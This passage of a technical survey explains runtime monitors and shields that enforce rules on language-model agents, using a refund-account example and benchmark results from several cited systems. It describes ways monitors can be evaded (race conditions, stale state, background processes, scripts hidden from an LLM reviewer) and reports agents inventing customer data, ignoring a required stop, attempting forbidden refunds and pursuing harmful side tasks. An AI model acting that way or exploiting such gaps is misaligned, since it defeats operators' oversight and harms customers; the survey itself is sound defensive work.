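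Their software builds this third type of shield by taking an agent's choices one at a time from a log and allowing each only if the worst possible total risk stays within the limit. An online version starts without a log and learns from the agent's own runs. It updates the shield only between runs, because updating it during a run can let the agent exceed the limit. The results below are for a simulated drone delivery with a 20% limit and an agent trained without regard to safety.

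| Shield | Probability of a bad state | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all |
| No risk tolerated | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield, additive version | 24.0% | almost all |
| Built online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The new shields allowed much more than the strict one and still respected the limit. But for an agent that acted at random in the same task, they allowed about 72% of actions, no more than the strict shield. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for refunds, because violations can happen, up to the chosen limit, and the limit holds only if the probabilities in the model are correct. Heck and colleagues assume that the whole model is known.

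### Learning the model from experience

If nobody can supply a model, software can try to learn one. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes software that builds an approximate model while the agent is training and regularly computes a new shield from it. The software treats situations as alike only if a long enough stretch of experience supports this. It can then block a dangerous action that the agent has not yet tried, if the model groups that action with one that ended badly.

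The model contains almost nothing at first, so a shield that blocked every unknown action would prevent the agent from learning. Waga and colleagues therefore allow actions that the agent has never tried. In their experiments, their shield significantly reduced the number of undesired events during training but could not rule them out. In the shop, such a shield would not hold back 40 dollars until its model included a chargeback.

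*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) applies a related idea to agents built on language models. Monitors that apply fixed rules to each step often react only when a violation is imminent. ProbGuard estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

For example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A developer lists yes-or-no conditions: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. Here, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" lead to the stove being on, a probability of 16.85%. These frequencies form a *Markov chain*, from which a model checker calculates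 the probability of never reaching the unsafe state.

Unlike the models behind a shield, the chain describes the agent and its environment together. ProbGuard's estimates therefore hold only while the agent behaves as it did in the recorded runs, whereas the safe set for refunds holds for any agent, including one an attacker controls. A planted instruction that changes the agent's behavior could make the estimates wrong when they are most needed.

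Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Response | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

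Stopping at the strict threshold prevented most unsafe behavior but left about nine tasks in ten unfinished. Warnings preserved most of the useful work, but the agent can ignore them, and about one run in seven was still unsafe.

In a driving simulator, ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation. With a threshold of 0.3, the average time between warning and violation ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the seven scenarios, and no safe run set off an alarm. A threshold of 0.7 increased the longest average to 38.66 seconds, but ProbGuard then raised an alarm on every safe run too, so the result at 0.3 is the meaningful one. At 0.3, the warning in two scenarios came a third of a second or less before the violation, which leaves little time to brake.

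With enough recorded runs, the estimates are mathematically guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to be within 0.1 of the true probability. Wang and colleagues calculate that this would take between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving and between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks. They used 30 runs per scenario or task, and they say their experiments test whether the warnings are useful and do not certify the models.

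More runs would not correct a badly chosen list of conditions. The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state. If a developer modeling the refund agent left out c, the chain would treat accounts with and without an open dispute as the same state and give both the same average risk, which is too low for one and too high for the other.

### When the monitor is unsure of the present state

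What has already happened can also be uncertain. For example, a monitor that prevents leaks may rely on a classifier, which can be wrong, to detect confidential information in messages. The monitor by Solko-Breslin and colleagues uses such uncertain facts to calculate an upper limit on the probability that a proposed tool call breaks the policy.

In one example, an agent wants to send text based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first message is sensitive and 0.25 that the second is. A monitor that applies a cutoff of 0.5 to each message treats both as harmless and allows the call. But the policy forbids the call if either message is sensitive. If the sensitivity of one message were independent of the other's, the probability of a violation would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59. If the messages were never both sensitive, it would be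 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. A monitor that cannot rule out the second case has to use 0.70, and with an overall limit of 0.5 it blocks the call.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute such limits without assuming that errors are independent. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts, so they use a faster one that may overestimate the risk but never underestimates it. The monitor may therefore block harmless calls, but it never allows a call that the exact calculation would have blocked. It assesses the proposed call but, unlike a shield, does not work out what outside events could do afterwards.

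The result also depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. Engineers can measure how often a tool fails, such as one that removes personal data from text, and use the upper bound of a confidence interval. If the tool makes no mistakes in 100 trials, that bound is still about 3% at 95% confidence. The individual risks may add up, so an agent that relies on the tool for 17 documents could have a worst-case risk of just over 50%. Long tasks can therefore exceed a fixed risk limit even when nothing has gone wrong.

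Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker cannot change how often the tools fail. They suggest that this assumption is justified if the tools receive only trusted input or are robust against manipulation. A refund agent reads messages from customers, any of whom could be the attacker, so the shop would have to show that its classifiers are robust.

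## Enforcing the rules on a language-model agent

The guard q + x + 40c ≤ b protects the account only if a monitor evaluates it every time the agent proposes a refund. The proof does not cover what happens after a refusal. A language-model agent usually keeps working on the task, so the outcome depends on how the monitor responds to a forbidden call and whether the agent can find a permitted one.

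### One refund on its way through the monitor

Suppose the account is in state (100, 0, 1), and the agent wants to refund 70 dollars.

1. The monitor intercepts approve(70) before it reaches the payment system.
2. It looks up b = 100, q = 0 and c = 1, along with any record of earlier calls that the rules need.
3. It evaluates the guard. Since 0 + 70 + 40 is 110, which exceeds 100, the guard is false.
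4. It responds, for example by refusing the call and telling the agent that at most 60 dollars are available.
5. It updates its records. The refused approval leaves q at 0. If the agent now proposes approve(60), the guard is true, the call takes effect and q becomes 60.

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), an early system of this kind, intercepts calls inside LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. It checks the rules before an action, after an action produces a result, and when the agent declares the task finished.

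The lookup in step 2 is difficult because the state can change while the monitor is reading it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that no other process changes the state of the agent's tools, but in the shop, the bank does. The refund guard still holds if the bank makes a move between the check and the approval, because neither settlement nor the chargeback changes b − q − 40c. It can fail if a second approval happens in that interval. If two copies of the agent each propose a refund of 35 dollars, both checks may find q = 0 and pass, which puts 70 dollars in the queue.

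The monitor can also approve a payment that overdraws the account if it mixes old and new values. Suppose the state is (100, 60, 1), and the monitor reads b = 100 just before a settlement and q = 0 just after it. The guard then appears to allow another 60 dollars, although the balance is now 40, and the next settlement takes the account to −20. The monitor therefore has to read b, q and c together, and finish each check and update before it starts the next.

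### Responding to a forbidden call

A rule in AgentSpec, the system by Wang and colleagues, can trigger four responses. For approve(70), they would work out as follows.

| Response | What happens to the refund | What happens to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | The customer gets nothing | All remaining work stops too |
| Refuse and explain | The agent can propose 60 dollars or tell the customer why it can't pay 70 | It continues if the agent finds a permitted alternative |
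| Substitute an action | The shop's code might approve 60 dollars instead | It continues, but the agent may already have promised 70 |
| Ask a person | An employee decides | It waits for the answer |

Asking a person for approval can weaken the guarantee. In AgentSpec, an action goes ahead if the person permits it, so an employee could approve the 70-dollar refund and the proof that b ≥ 0 would no longer apply. To keep the proof, the shop would have to ask the employee only about refunds that already satisfy the guard.

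Substitution needs a well-chosen replacement. For a simulated self-driving car, Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that adjusts the car's following, yielding and overtaking distances when another vehicle comes within 10 meters. A language model wrote a cruder rule that made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within 5 meters.

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) send refusals back to the agent, because asking the user about every blocked call would leave enforcement to the user. Li and colleagues let the operator choose between halting the run, asking the user, and restoring an earlier copy of the agent's workspace so that the agent can plan again. Restoring a copy can undo changes to files, but not a refund the bank has already paid.

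Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) give an example of a successful refusal in *The Verifier Tax*. A passenger asked for a full refund on a cheap ticket and claimed to have booked it ten hours earlier. The reservation was more than a day old and had no insurance, so the airline's policy ruled out a refund. The agent tried to issue the refund anyway, but a checking component blocked the call and gave the reason. The agent then explained the policy, kept to the recorded booking date when the passenger objected, and transferred the case to a person.

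### What a rule can refer to

Cedar, a language for authorization rules, evaluates one request at a time. Li and colleagues explain that such languages determine whether a particular user may perform a particular action on a particular resource, given their attributes. Cedar can therefore check the refund guard if the program making the request supplies b, q and c. It can also check a limit of three approvals between settlements if that program keeps the count, which makes the program part of the trusted base.

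An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. If all the conditions are true, the response follows. The refund guard could look like this:

```
rule @protect_balance
trigger approve
check
    !covered
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

Here `covered` is a short function the shop wrote that returns true when q + x + 40c ≤ b. The exclamation mark means "not". `llm_self_examine` reports the violation to the language model so it can plan another action.

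Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, instead uses statements about the whole run. In its notation, the same rule could be:

```
Forall(approve(amount = x), state(covered(x)) == true)
```

This means every approval in the run must pass the test, and the rule doesn't specify a response. Both versions put the inequality inside `covered`, so if the programmer forgets the term 40c there, both systems will enforce the wrong guard without any error.

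Agent-C can also express rules about the sequence of calls. Under one rule that Kamath and colleagues wrote for an online shop, the agent may open an order only after it has successfully looked up a customer by email address, and only if that customer owns the order. Other kinds of rule require a later call, such as closing a file after opening it.

To check a proposed call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run, translates the record and the rules into logic, and gives both to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Agent-C allows the call if at least one continuation of the run would satisfy the rules, whereas a shield allows it only if the rules can be kept whatever happens next. If the rule required only that the balance stay non-negative, Agent-C would allow approve(70), because in some continuations the chargeback never comes. The shop therefore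 still has to work out the stronger guard first.

A rule that requires a later call raises the liveness problem again. Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent may still close it later. If the agent then tries to finish without closing the file, the run ends with an error status. The proof of compliance covers only runs that end normally.

AgentSpec passes the whole run so far to each condition, so programmers could write their own search through earlier calls, but Li and colleagues describe it as judging one pending action at a time. Their own language, VIGIL, has built-in forms for common rules about sequences. These can forbid a step, require one step before or after another, or forbid a step until something else has happened. A variable can tie two steps to the same value, so a rule in the shop could require the agent to look up the same order it is refunding. VIGIL also uses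 Z3, which detects violations and identifies the call that broke the rule.

All three of these systems allow any call that no rule mentions. In Sapien, the system by Tiffany and colleagues, the policy instead describes the permitted sequences of calls, and the monitor refuses everything else. If the shop added a tool for issuing store credit and forgot to update the rules, the first three systems would let the agent use the tool freely, while Sapien would refuse every call to it.

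Sapien's policies look like the patterns that programmers use to search text. A dot means "followed by", a plus sign means "or", and an asterisk allows any number of repetitions. Tiffany and colleagues use the example of a user who writes "refund the person who sent me money last week". In their notation, a policy for this task could be:

```
list_transactions@t . send_money(to = PREDICATE(sender_in_t),
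                                 amount = PREDICATE(amount_in_t))
```

The agent must first list the transactions, which the policy stores as t. It may then send money only to a sender in t, and only in an amount that appears there. A plain list of permitted tools would let the agent send any amount to anyone. If the policy checks the recipient and the amount separately, the agent could still pay one sender an amount that came from another.

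When a user delegates part of a policy to another source, as in "complete the items on my to-do list", Sapien can leave that part open and fill it in only after the agent has fetched the list. The policy can also use a language model to answer yes-or-no questions that code can't decide, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document.

### Checking a call while the model is writing it

Most monitors wait for a complete call and then accept or refuse it. If the agent runs on a model whose internal probabilities are accessible, Agent-C can intervene earlier. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and chooses each one from a range of more or less probable candidates. Agent-C uses this as follows:

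1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where a number belongs, Agent-C discards that argument and has the model write it again.
3. When the call is complete, Z3 checks it against the rules.
4. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards everything back to the tool's name and makes the model choose again, with a penalty on the choice that failed.
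5. If the model produces no permitted call within a fixed number of attempts, it receives an error message instead.

In the shop, the model might write approve(70), have that call discarded at step 4, and then write approve(60). The forbidden call never reaches the payment system or the conversation.

Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all these probabilities, so with those models Agent-C has to discard the whole call and send the entire prompt again. This method enforces the same rules but uses more tokens. With the small model Qwen3-8B on shop tasks, it raised the average output per model call from 359 to 600 tokens and lowered the share of tasks completed within the rules from 42.1% to 36.5%.

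### Results for AgentSpec

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, which they identify by framework rather than by language model. The first wrote and ran code in response to 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. They report that AgentSpec intercepted the risk in over 90% of cases. Their counts by category add up to 422 attempts to run code, of which the rules flagged 333, or 79%. In two categories the rules flagged nothing because, on inspection, the agent's code did not contain the fault the instruction asked for. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of attempts.

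Some rules were too broad or too narrow. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. The rules flagged only 3 of 25 attempts in the category for code that leaks secrets indirectly, for example through its running time.

The second agent planned household tasks for a robot. Without AgentSpec, it carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, including 79% of the instructions that risked breaking or dropping something. With AgentSpec, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The third agent drove a simulated car through eight scenarios that had previously led it to break traffic rules or fail to finish its journey, and with AgentSpec it passed all eight.

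The checks took a few milliseconds, while an average run took about 10 seconds for the household agent and 25 for the coding agent. These are good results for known hazards, but Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so a hazard nobody had described could still get through.

### Results for Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, an agent talks to a customer played by another language model, changes records in a database, and has to follow a written company policy. The table gives the share of tasks that agents completed correctly without breaking the policy.

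| Model | Shop, no monitor | Shop, Agent-C | Airline, no monitor | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Enforcement can raise these figures because a task completed by breaking the policy counts as a failure. The small models gained most, since they broke the rules most often. Without a monitor, Qwen3-8B followed the shop's policy in 23% of tasks, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agent-C did not always beat AgentSpec, which scored slightly higher, at 38.7%, with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks.

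With Agent-C, every model followed the policy in every run. The proof predicts this for the rules as Kamath and colleagues encoded them, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The rule that some actions require the customer's explicit consent is weaker than it seems. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records this consent, but if the agent can call the tool when the customer hasn't agreed, the record still satisfies the rule. The refund agent that could mark its own refunds as reviewed had the same flaw.

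Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks for each company in which the customer asks for something forbidden. In one, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions prohibited this, but with Agent-C it refused and passed the case to a person. Across the hostile shop tasks, it carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without a monitor and never with Agent-C. A stronger model can therefore gain little from a monitor on ordinary tasks and still need one against a hostile customer.

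Agent-C also slows the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds, compared with 333 without a monitor.

### Results for the systems that judge sequences

On the recorded runs in which VIGIL found 96% of the violations, AgentSpec found 47% and Claude Opus 4.6, which read each whole run as a judge, found 67%. Li and colleagues also compared VIGIL and AgentSpec on two benchmarks in which a single call usually reveals the violation. AgentSpec came within three percentage points of VIGIL on these, so rules about sequences mainly help with violations spread over several calls.

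Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with instructions and tools that companies and open-source projects had published for agents. VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. In one violation, instructions from the software company Databricks required the agent to stop if a program was out of date. The version check failed, but the agent used the program anyway. The researchers replaced outside programs with stand-ins that only logged each call, so the results show which calls VIGIL would have blocked but not how the agents would have reacted.

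Tiffany and colleagues tested whether agents could still complete their tasks under Sapien and whether its policies prevented attacks. Agents based on four models completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it, within a few percentage points. To measure security, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, as Moon and Varshney do in their proof, and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would carry out the attack. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, and 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. On Toolathlon, this was about twice as many as a list of permitted tools ruled out. Tiffany and colleagues say that even a policy in Sapien's language generally permits some sequences of calls that are not appropriate to the task.

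### The verifier-tax study

Sah and colleagues studied what happens after a refusal. They also used the 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, but with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared three designs:

- The model calls tools directly, with no checks.
- The model plans, proposes an action and then checks the proposal for general errors, in three separate roles.
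- The model works in the same three roles, but the checking role, called the verifier, also receives the company's rules.

The verifier is a language model applying written instructions, and it comes with no formal guarantee. If the verifier rejects a proposal, the agent can revise it. After three rejections in one turn, the system carries out the last proposal anyway, which a reference monitor would never do. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, so it had little effect on the results.

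The researchers ran every combination three times, for a total of 2,970 runs. The table compares the first design with the third. A success is safe if the agent broke no rule at any point in the run.

| Model and company | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier | Tokens with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
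| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

Sah and colleagues call the extra computation the verifier tax. The verifier more than doubled the number of tokens in most settings but changed the success rate very little. Safe success was close to zero with or without the verifier, so the study doesn't show that enforcement stopped these agents from completing tasks safely.

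The study's best-known figure is that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions. The paper's introduction and conclusion describe this as 94% of episodes, meaning whole runs, but the section that calculates the rate counts individual proposals and gives 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. The difference matters because a single forbidden call that gets through makes the whole run unsafe. If an agent makes ten forbidden proposals and the verifier independently catches each with a probability of 94.1%, it will catch all ten only 54% of the time.

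In their review, Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe success to agents turning to other unsafe ways of reaching the goal. Sah and colleagues instead found that agents usually failed to work out a permitted alternative after a refusal, and repeated themselves or stalled. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, raising the limit from 15 to 30 turns increased success only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 brought no further gain.

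The agents did take an unsafe shortcut by inventing customer details. Refusals can't explain this, because the agents did it without a verifier as well. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give any identifying information. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, the simulated shop accepted this, and the task counted as a success. Invented data of this kind accounted for most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the shop.

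The verifier's instructions required it to approve every tool that searches for a customer, because the agent needs such a search to establish who the customer is. A search for an invented person would therefore pass. This gap in the rules, rather than the agents' inability to recover, seems to explain part of the poor result.

The models succeeded in 21.3% of runs with no verifier rejections or tool errors, which is the baseline for judging recovery. They succeeded in 18.7% of runs in which the verifier rejected at least one proposal but no tool reported an error. Both figures include unsafe successes. A rejection alone thus reduced the chance of success only slightly, and these models failed at most tasks even when nothing blocked them. When a run had both a rejection and a tool error, the success rate fell to 7.7%.

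Sah and colleagues caution that much larger models might recover differently. The Agent-C results come from the same benchmark and include stronger models, but they don't replicate the study because the rules, simulated customers and enforcement method all differ. They suggest that small models can complete many tasks safely under a better monitor. With Agent-C, Qwen3-8B, which is slightly smaller than GLM-4-9B, completed 42% of the shop tasks within the rules.

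One likely reason is that Agent-C's rule about opening an order compares the customer the agent found with the order's recorded owner, so an invented customer fails the check. Sah and colleagues propose a similar remedy, in which ordinary code rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. This does not rely on a language model's judgement, but it would still accept a real customer's identifier that the agent had found by guessing a name.

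## Checking that actions do what the model says they do

The monitors described so far check what an agent asks for, then update their records assuming that each approved action has exactly the effect specified in the model. If an action has a different effect, the record becomes wrong, and the monitor keeps applying a correct rule to it. This part of the model gap can occur even when effect exclusivity holds and nothing bypasses the boundary.

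### A refund that the bank pays twice

Suppose the refund account is in state (100, 0, 1), and the monitor enforces the guard q + x + 40c ≤ b. The agent proposes approve(30), and the monitor allows it. The payment system adds 30 dollars to the queue, but its reply never arrives. After a minute, the shop's software assumes the request failed and sends it again. The payment system queues another 30 dollars and this time confirms. The monitor has received only one confirmation, so it records q = 30.

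| Step | Monitor's record (b, q, c) | Real values (b, q, c) |
|---|---|---|
| start | (100, 0, 1) | (100, 0, 1) |
| approve(30), no reply | (100, 0, 1) | (100, 30, 1) |
| the same request again | (100, 30, 1) | (100, 60, 1) |
| approve(30) for another customer | (100, 60, 1) | (100, 90, 1) |
| settle | (40, 0, 1) | (10, 0, 1) |
| charge back | (0, 0, 0) | (−30, 0, 0) |

The guard allows the approval for the other customer because 30 + 30 + 40 is exactly 100. The record then has q = 60, but the shop owes 90 dollars. In every row, the recorded values satisfy the invariant b − q ≥ 40c. The proof is valid and the monitor applied the guard correctly, but the account still ends at −30 dollars.

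Comparing the two balances after settlement reveals the error. The record shows 40 dollars and the bank holds 10, so 30 dollars are missing, but the chargeback has not happened yet. The shop can pay 30 dollars into the account before the customer disputes the payment. The monitor cannot prevent the overdraft by itself by then, because refusing further approvals does not stop a chargeback.

An earlier comparison would have been enough. Suppose the bank settles after the repeated request, before the agent approves anything else. The record then shows 70 dollars, but the bank has 40. If the monitor replaces its own figure with the bank's, the guard refuses every further approval, and a chargeback leaves the balance at 0. Before any settlement, both balances are still 100 dollars, so only a comparison of the queues would show the difference.

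The shop can also prevent the duplicate by giving each approval a unique number and having the payment system ignore numbers it has already processed. The trusted base then includes the payment system's handling of these numbers. Alternatively, the monitor can add the amount to q whenever the software sends a request, and subtract it only after the payment system confirms that it queued nothing. In the example, the record would have q = 60 after the repeated request, and the guard would refuse another 30 dollars. If the first request had failed, the shop would hold back 30 dollars unnecessarily until it found out.

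### When the state changes between check and effect

The record can also be correct when the monitor checks it but out of date by the time the action takes effect. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. Operating systems have long had such errors. For example, one program may check a file, and another may replace the file before the first program opens it. Agents built on language models leave more time for such changes because the model must process each result before making the next call.

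Several agents can cause a related error even if each of them follows the rules. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes two agents that share a budget of 100,000 dollars. One plans to spend 45,000 dollars and the other 60,000. Each sees only its own part of the state and finds its purchase within the limit, but together they spend 105,000. Database researchers call this *write skew*. Each agent writes its own entry, so a system that checks only for conflicting changes to the same entry does not detect the error.

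In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes. One component, which has access to the whole state, commits only the proposals that preserve the declared invariants and logs every decision. If it accepts the $45,000 purchase, it rejects the $60,000 one because only $55,000 remains. Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose. The proof does not cover whether the surrounding software records outside events accurately, so the design would prevent the overspending but not the double refund.

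*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) gives a more general argument for combining the decision and the change. It compares systems that do both in one indivisible (*atomic*) step with systems that decide first and act later. Suppose an outside event can make a permitted action forbidden at any moment. If the steps are separate, the event can occur after the check succeeds but before the action takes effect, and the system then carries out a forbidden action. Fernandez concludes that a better policy cannot prevent this.

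The refund guard shows how a policy can at least narrow the gap. Once an approval has passed the check, only another approval can make it forbidden, so the bank doesn't have to stop while the monitor works. In general, designers can reduce the number of operations that need to be atomic by choosing a guard that outside events cannot break.

A database can make a check and an update atomic by placing both in one transaction. The shop cannot include the bank's payment in its transaction, because the bank runs a separate system. But it can include the check and the increase in q, and send the payment request only after the transaction succeeds. The guard for any later approval is then evaluated with a value of q that already includes this payment.

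Fernandez also shows that an action can satisfy the guard when a person is asked to approve it but violate the guard by the time the person answers. Suppose the account is in state (100, 0, 1) and the shop asks an employee about a 40-dollar refund. The refund satisfies the guard at that point, since 0 + 40 + 40 is 80. While the employee is at lunch, the agent approves 30 dollars for another customer. When the employee agrees to the 40-dollar refund, the sum is 30 + 40 + 40, or 110, so the monitor has to refuse it, which it can do only if it evaluates the guard again at that moment.

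To find out how common such errors could be, Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an earlier call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it not having changed. Lilienthal and Hong tested three defenses:

- They rewrote the user's request to discourage plans with this weakness. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
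- They had GPT-4o label risky pairs of tools, and built a monitor that looks for those pairs. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
- They fused risky pairs into single tools. In one test environment, this cut the average time between the two operations from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defenses, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. It would make sense if it covered only the cases that the automatic monitor detected, but the paper does not explain the difference. The fused tools make an error less likely by removing the language model's processing time, but the operation is still not strictly atomic, because the data can still change during the remaining 0.07 seconds. Only the service that holds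 the data can close this gap, by checking and changing the data in one step.

### When a request does not show its effects

The request approve(30) at least shows what it is supposed to do, but a shell command that runs a script may show very little about which files the script will read or where it will send data. If the monitor lets the command run to observe its effects, it may detect harm only after it has occurred.

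Tether, the system by Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, solves this by running each command in isolation first:

1. The command runs on a temporary layer above the real file system. It can read the existing files, but its changes go into a separate area.
2. A tracing program records the command's requests to the operating system, and a local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
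3. Tether translates this record into a sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, such as reading, copying or deleting a file, uploading a file, and gaining administrator rights.
4. The monitor checks these actions against the policy. The proxy forwards or drops each network request accordingly.
5. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the stored changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

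Tether applies the changes it has already examined instead of running the command again, because a second run could behave differently. However, the proxy forwards permitted network requests while the command is still running. If a later action breaks the policy, Tether can discard the file changes but cannot recall those requests. Trial execution also would not have revealed the double refund, because an isolated copy of the shop's system can't show what the real payment system will do.

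**Labels that follow the data.** Whether an upload is acceptable depends on where the file's contents came from. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to upload a status report but not the company's inventory.

| Command | Label of the report at that point | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | changes from Public to Sensitive | allow |
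| Upload the report | Sensitive | refuse |

The first and last commands are identical, but the report's label has changed. Tether keeps a label σ(r) for every file or network address r, and a label T for whatever the language model has read so far. Confidentiality labels range from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and a separate label marks data as Trusted or Untrusted. In simplified form, the main rules are as follows, where ⊔ means the more restrictive combination of two labels:

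- Reading r changes T to T ⊔ σ(r).
- Writing to r changes σ(r) to σ(r) ⊔ T.
- Copying r to d gives d the label σ(r) and leaves T unchanged.

A single rule about uploads therefore works after any number of copies. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon Web Services that searches a log of past events. Dogwood needs a separate pattern for each additional copy between the inventory and the upload, or a broad rule that also blocks harmless uploads.

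The labels are also more precise than the two-state automaton for "no upload after reading a secret". After copying the inventory, the agent can still upload an unrelated public file, because copying leaves T unchanged. But if the language model itself reads the inventory, T rises and no action lowers it again, so the policy blocks all later uploads to outside addresses.

Tether cannot determine from the operating system's records exactly which data a program used. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether assumes the first file's contents went into the second. This assumption can block harmless work, but it avoids missing a flow of data.

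The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested has 24 rules, enough to make mistakes hard to spot, so they stated seven invariants and proved in Lean that the policy preserves them. The proofs use induction on the sequence of actions, like the proof that b − q ≥ 40c, and therefore cover runs of any length from any initial state. A language model helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them.

| Invariant | What it rules out |
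|---|---|
| No secret access | Secret data reaches the language model, on a run that starts without any |
| No tainted escalation | The agent gains extra rights after it has read Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data |
| System integrity | The agent changes, creates or deletes a protected system file that is not on a list of exceptions |
| No tainted protected edits | The agent changes any protected file except a cache after it has read Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data |
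| No exfiltration | Secret data leaves the local network, or Sensitive data goes beyond it and the application's own services |
| Host blocklist | The agent sends data to a blocked address |
| Host allowlist | If the task has a list of permitted addresses, the agent contacts an outside address that is not on it |

These seven theorems are about abstract actions, so they remain true even if Tether translates a real effect wrongly. If Tether misses a copy, for example, it gives the new file too low a label, and the monitor may allow an upload that it should refuse. Sistla and colleagues call the translation from real effects to abstract actions the *semantic contract*, and they tested it instead of proving it. They generated file operations for which they already knew the right abstract actions, carried them out in many different ways, and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones.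 They also used a language model to search for ways around the monitor. They fixed the faults they found, and the last version withstood every attempt within its scope, though such tests cannot prove that the translation has no gaps left.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent did only ordinary work, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. The researchers compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews proposed commands.

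| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Of the 344 harmful runs, 199 come from MonitoringBenchHonest and 145 from LinuxArena. Auto Mode never detected attacks hidden inside scripts. When it had Tether's policy, it blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether did but let 37 harmful ones through.

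Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not asked for, and 7 contacted an address that the task had not declared. Sistla and colleagues consider these refusals correct and suggest that the monitor could ask the user instead. Tether blocked the other 17 because it makes cautious assumptions. A text search across the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether has to treat them as read by the agent.

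All these figures cover only runs whose actions Tether can trace and model. Sistla and colleagues excluded several groups:

- Some runs depended on outside services that the researchers could not imitate, or could not be replayed from start to finish for another reason.
- Some started background processes. Tether's tracing ends with the command in the foreground, so it would miss whatever those processes did later.
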